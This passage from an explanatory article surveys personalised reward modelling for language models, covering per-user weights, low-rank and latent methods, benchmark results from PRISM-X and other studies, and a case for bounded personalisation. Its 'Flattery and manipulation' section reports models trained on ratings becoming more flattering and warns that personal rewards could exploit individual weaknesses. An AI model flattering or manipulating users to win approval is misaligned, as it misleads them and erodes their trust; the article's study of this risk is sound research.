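Both new models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means, so the whole improvement comes from the cautious scoring. Cautious scoring reduced accuracy on helpfulness by at most two percentage points, which is a good result for data that doesn't include the raters' instructions. A developer who has those instructions could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide explicitly how to combine them.

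Cautious scoring makes sense when the low end of the range represents harm. It would not help the answer that mentions the college grant, because it penalises any answer that people disagree about, and they disagree more about that one.

### Shared dimensions with personal weights

A distribution can show that people disagree about an answer, but not which side a particular user is on. Few people make enough comparisons for a reward model of their own. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a compromise in which everyone shares a few reward dimensions and each person h has their own weights:

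r_h(x, y) = w_h1 · φ₁(x, y) + w_h2 · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_hd · φ_d(x, y)

Training fits the dimensions φ and the raters' weights together, from comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater number. Nobody has to name the dimensions in advance. Giving each rater a separate β is the special case with only one dimension. With several dimensions, a rater who dislikes caution can have a negative weight on caution and a normal weight on accuracy, so disagreeing on one subject no longer makes the rater look careless about everything.

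#### Fitting a new user

For a new user, the dimensions stay fixed and only the d weights need fitting, using the usual loss summed over that user's comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and reliable to solve.

Suppose the dimensions are caution and warmth. A new user sees four pairs of answers that are equally warm but differ by 1 in caution, and picks the more cautious answer once. In four other pairs, the answers are equally cautious but differ by 1 in warmth, and the user picks the warmer answer three times. The best-fitting weights are log(1/3) = −1.10 for caution and log(3/1) = 1.10 for warmth. If a new answer is warmer than its rival by 2 and more cautious by 1, the reward difference is 2 × 1.10 − 1.10 = 1.10, so the model predicts that the user will choose it 75% of the time.

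Chance can strongly affect results from eight comparisons, because someone who didn't care about warmth would still have a 31% chance of picking the warmer answer in at least three out of four. As with any fitted reward, the weights also combine how much the user cares with how reliably the user chooses.

#### How much there is to gain

In the earlier example, seven raters favoured caution, three favoured brevity, and each chose their preferred answer 73% of the time. A model that predicts "cautious" for everyone is right 59% of the time, while one that uses each rater's group is right 73% of the time. No model can do better, because each rater chose the other answer 27% of the time. If all ten favoured caution, the personal weights would add parameters to fit without improving accuracy.

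Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each simulated user liked or disliked each property. Given 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices, and somewhat more given 30 comparisons. When it picked the best of up to 40 candidate responses, the simulated users preferred its choice more often than they preferred a standard reward model's.

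Refitting only the last layer of a standard reward model to each user didn't help, so the shared dimensions have to come from training that distinguishes the raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given a user's ten comparisons in the prompt, but the test was odd because it involved choosing answers by counting adverbs, which few people do.

The paper also has a theorem about how to collect the data. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the gap between the model's loss on the training data and its loss on people in general is at most proportional to

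√[(variation within a person / n + variation between people) / m]

for m raters who make n comparisons each. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term, so with a fixed number of raters some error always remains. If the two kinds of variation are equal, 1,000 comparisons from 100 raters give a bound 2.3 times as large as one comparison from each of 1,000 raters. But this describes how well training results carry over to new people, not how good those results are. One comparison says very little about a rater's weights, so a developer will want more than one from each.

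### Other ways to find the dimensions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, arrived at the same design from film recommendation. The rewards form a table with a row for every user and a column for every response. Comparisons reveal very little of this table, but if every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, a small part is enough to estimate the rest. Such a table has low rank, which gives the method its name. An existing reward model turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and *LoRe* learns to reduce these to a few basic rewards. Each user's reward is a weighted average of the basic rewards, with positive weights that add up to one.

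Researchers can also look for dimensions without knowing who the raters are. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the internal numbers that a language model computes for each response. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected response's numbers from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward, and Luo and colleagues call the set a decomposed reward model. According to Sun and van der Schaar, the first direction matches the majority's preference and later ones pick up other attributes.

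For a new user, the weight of direction i depends on its average loss Lᵢ on the user's comparisons:

weight of i = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σ exp(−Lⱼ)

These weights depend only weakly on the data. A direction that predicts the user's choices very well, with a loss of 0.2, gets 1.6 times the weight of one that always predicts 50–50, with a loss of 0.69.

Among the first 100 directions for a 2-billion-parameter model, the best one for humour identified the funnier response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a single reward trained on the same comparisons. Luo and colleagues chose the best direction using the test data, but luck can't explain the result, because the best of 100 random guessers would score only about 65% on a test of 80 comparisons. The directions evidently capture real attributes of text. However, the benchmarks test attributes such as humour and scientific rigour, not the preferences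 of individual people, and responses may vary along a direction that people don't disagree about.

### A latent description of each user

Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning in 2024. One neural network, the encoder, compresses a user's past comparisons into a short list of numbers z, the latent description. A second network takes the prompt x, the response y and z, and outputs the reward r(x, y, z). Random noise in z during training forces the second network to give sensible rewards for descriptions near those in the training data, which should help with new users.

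This design can represent tastes that are not weighted sums of shared dimensions, and it needs no fitting for a new user because the encoder produces z directly. But the encoder must have learned to interpret such a user's comparisons. Bose and colleagues found that giving it more comparisons from a new user hardly changed its predictions, while *LoRe* kept improving.

In simulations, the latent model and reward features can perform about equally well. Barreto and colleagues approximated Poddar and colleagues' experiment, in which the test users also appear in the training data, and measured 61.6% accuracy for reward features. Poddar and colleagues had reported 61.5% for the latent model.

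### Tests on real people

In January 2026, *One Adapts to Any* by Cai, Li and colleagues compared these methods again on the two sources of real users' preferences that Bose and colleagues had used, PRISM and a set of comparisons of Reddit post summaries by 40 workers. It also added a new method, which learns starting weights that predict a new user's preferences well after one small adjustment based on that user's comparisons. The table shows accuracy for users who were not in the training data.

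| Test | Users | Data from each new user | One pooled reward | Latent description | Low-rank | Learned starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (Bose) | Simulated | 9 comparisons | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% | – |
| Reddit (Bose) | Real | 50 comparisons | 60.0% | 62.1% | 66.2% | – |
| Reddit (Cai) | Real | 50 comparisons | 67.8% | 67.7% | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| PRISM (Bose) | Real | About 4 comparisons | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% | – |
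| PRISM (Cai) | Real | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.0% | 63.1% | 65.2% |

*LoRe*'s ten-point lead on PRISM disappeared in the newer test, where it scored slightly below the pooled reward. On Reddit, the pooled reward scored almost eight points higher in the newer test than in the original, which is more than any method gained from personalising. Much of *LoRe*'s original advantage may therefore have come from a weak pooled reward rather than from modelling individuals well.

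The new method leads on PRISM by one percentage point, and part of that lead comes from a newer base model. With the base model that most of the other methods used, it scored 64.9%. Cai and colleagues emphasise that it does better for the users it predicts worst, though its accuracy for the worst tenth was only 38%. That low figure may be mostly luck, because a model that was right 65% of the time for every user would average 37% for the worst tenth if each user had ten test comparisons.

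The task is difficult for language models too. *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) reported that the best model it tested, Gemini-3-Flash, was less than 76% accurate in all three subject areas. InternLM2-7B-reward, a small general-purpose reward model, scored between 66% and 75%.

#### Asking the same people two years later

Predicting people's past choices is only a proxy for giving them better answers, which *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly. Two years after the PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. All four were versions of Llama 3.1, mostly with 8 billion parameters. The first was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings using DPO. The second, the personal model, had the same training plus a short learned code for each user, built from shared components much like *LoRe*'s. The third received a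 written profile of the user in its prompt, and the fourth was the generic model.

| Model | Chosen as the best first response |
|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% |
| Pooled | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Generic with a written profile | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group of people. The personal code added about three percentage points, which was on the edge of statistical significance. After a longer conversation, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points out of 100 above the generic one, and the personal model 1.5 points above the pooled one. The models with profiles did poorly, but they also wrote shorter answers and people tended to choose longer ones, so the result doesn't prove that prompts can't personalise a model.

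Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real users. But even when given the participant's conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. People's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. Tests on role-played users may therefore show which method is better on average, but they are poor evidence that a method has captured any particular person's preferences.

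### Letting the user choose from several answers

A model can serve different tastes without learning who has which by offering several answers and letting the user pick one. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) derived the best possible guarantee for how often a random user will like at least one of the model's k answers as much as a rival model's single answer. The guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one answer, 67% for two and 90% for nine.

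If we draw k + 1 answers from the same policy, each has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the user's single favourite. Cai and Zheng prove that there is a policy against which no rival answer does better than one more draw from that policy. The user therefore prefers the rival to all k of the policy's answers at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No method can guarantee a lower rate, because if people's rankings of a vast number of answers had nothing in common, a new answer would beat any k others with probability 1/(k + 1).

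They find this policy by extending NLHF's game from two players to k + 1, with each player trying to write the answer that the user likes best. Extra answers don't help ordinary NLHF when it has settled on one response. In the grant example, it would leave the grant out of every answer. If users choose without error, the policy for two answers includes the grant in each with probability 1/3, so a low-income student sees it 56% of the time. With the policy for five answers, the student sees it 94% of the time.

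These results are purely theoretical and don't account for the effort of reading five answers. They also assume that users can recognise the best answer for them. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might choose a different answer, and a patient usually can't tell which of two diagnoses is right. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could choose on the user's behalf, based on past behaviour, but that model would be a personal reward model.

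### The case for personal rewards

Gârbacea (2026) argued in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people share the majority's taste on each of five unrelated matters, such as formality and length, only about 8% share it on all five. Someone in the minority on several of these matters gets a model that goes against their taste on each of them.

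Gârbacea also argues that personalisation can help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. Two readers who disagree about the twenty words of caution on South African politics can each get the answer they prefer, so the developer doesn't need to compare their utilities or choose a voting rule. This is an advantage over every method of combining raters' preferences, provided that an answer affects only the person who reads it.

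Gârbacea answers the objection that pooled models are already good enough by arguing that satisfied users have never tried the alternative, and that high average satisfaction can hide people whom the model serves badly. *PRISM-X* gave people the alternative, and on average they liked it only slightly better. It used a small model and a few old ratings per person, so better data might produce larger gains. The existing evidence supports Gârbacea's claim that the alternative is better more strongly than it supports the claim that the change is urgent.

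#### Sparse and changing data

According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is still the only public dataset in which the same person scores several models' responses to one prompt and also fills in a survey of their preferences. Most of the evidence about personalisation for real users therefore comes from the same 1,500 people.

Another worry is that preferences are unstable, since people often contradict their own ratings. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as those about style, are more stable than others. Kirk and colleagues' results give this some support. Their participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92% said it still reflected their preferences. However, general statements can remain stable while judgments of particular answers vary, and the methods above mostly learn from those judgments.

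#### Flattery and manipulation

A reward model fitted to a user's ratings can favor flattery if the user likes it. In *PRISM-X*, a language model scored responses for several traits on ten-point scales. Training on people's ratings raised the score for flattery by 0.5 points and the score for acting like a friend by 0.6, and participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of either trait. These figures combine the personal and pooled models, so they show a problem with learning from short-term ratings in general. A personal reward model could make the problem worse by learning which kind of flattery works on each user.

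Gârbacea accepts that a system with a detailed profile of its user could manipulate them, confirm what they already believe, or keep their values from developing. She replies that a pooled model also influences people, by pushing everyone towards the same norms. That is true, but the risks are different because a pooled reward contains no information about a particular person's weaknesses. Her practical proposals are more convincing. They include letting users see, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them, and deliberately showing them other points of view.

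#### Privacy

A record of someone's choices can reveal their politics, health or finances even if the person never mentions them. Shared dimensions reduce how much data a company must keep. Barreto and colleagues point out that a user's weights can be fitted on the user's own device, so the comparisons behind them could stay there. But the weights still describe the person, and learning the dimensions requires many people's linked comparisons.

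Users also care how the system gets its information. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave methods that use explicit judgments an acceptability rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

### Shared limits and a default

An answer can affect people other than the user. Someone who asks for a fake restaurant review may be delighted with the result, but the restaurant and its customers don't rate it. A model trained on a fully personal reward would also confirm a user's mistaken belief that Zuma is still president of South Africa.

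Gârbacea therefore proposes bounded personalisation, with three categories:

- Style, tone, length and level of expertise can follow the user's preferences.
- Value-laden or emotionally sensitive subjects can too, but only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.
- Factual accuracy, safety and harm to others must follow the same rules for everyone.

This is a sensible division, but somebody has to decide where to draw the lines, and people disagree about that too. For example, classifying a warning about a drug interaction as style or as safety will affect what every user sees. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and decisions that people can contest. The people deliberating would still need a rule for reaching a decision, and the available rules have the same weaknesses here as they do for combining raters' preferences.

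The shared dimensions also depend on the group. Cai and colleagues' method uses only two. If a small minority cares about something those dimensions don't capture, no setting of the weights can represent that preference, however many comparisons the minority makes.

The same problem arises with new users, because the model has nothing to personalise from. The personal model in *PRISM-X* gives them a generic code, which it learns by treating all raters' choices as if they came from one person. A student who opens the college admissions chatbot for the first time would get answers based on that code. If most of the raters came from high-income families, those answers would probably leave out the grant, and the student might never see or rate an answer that mentions it.
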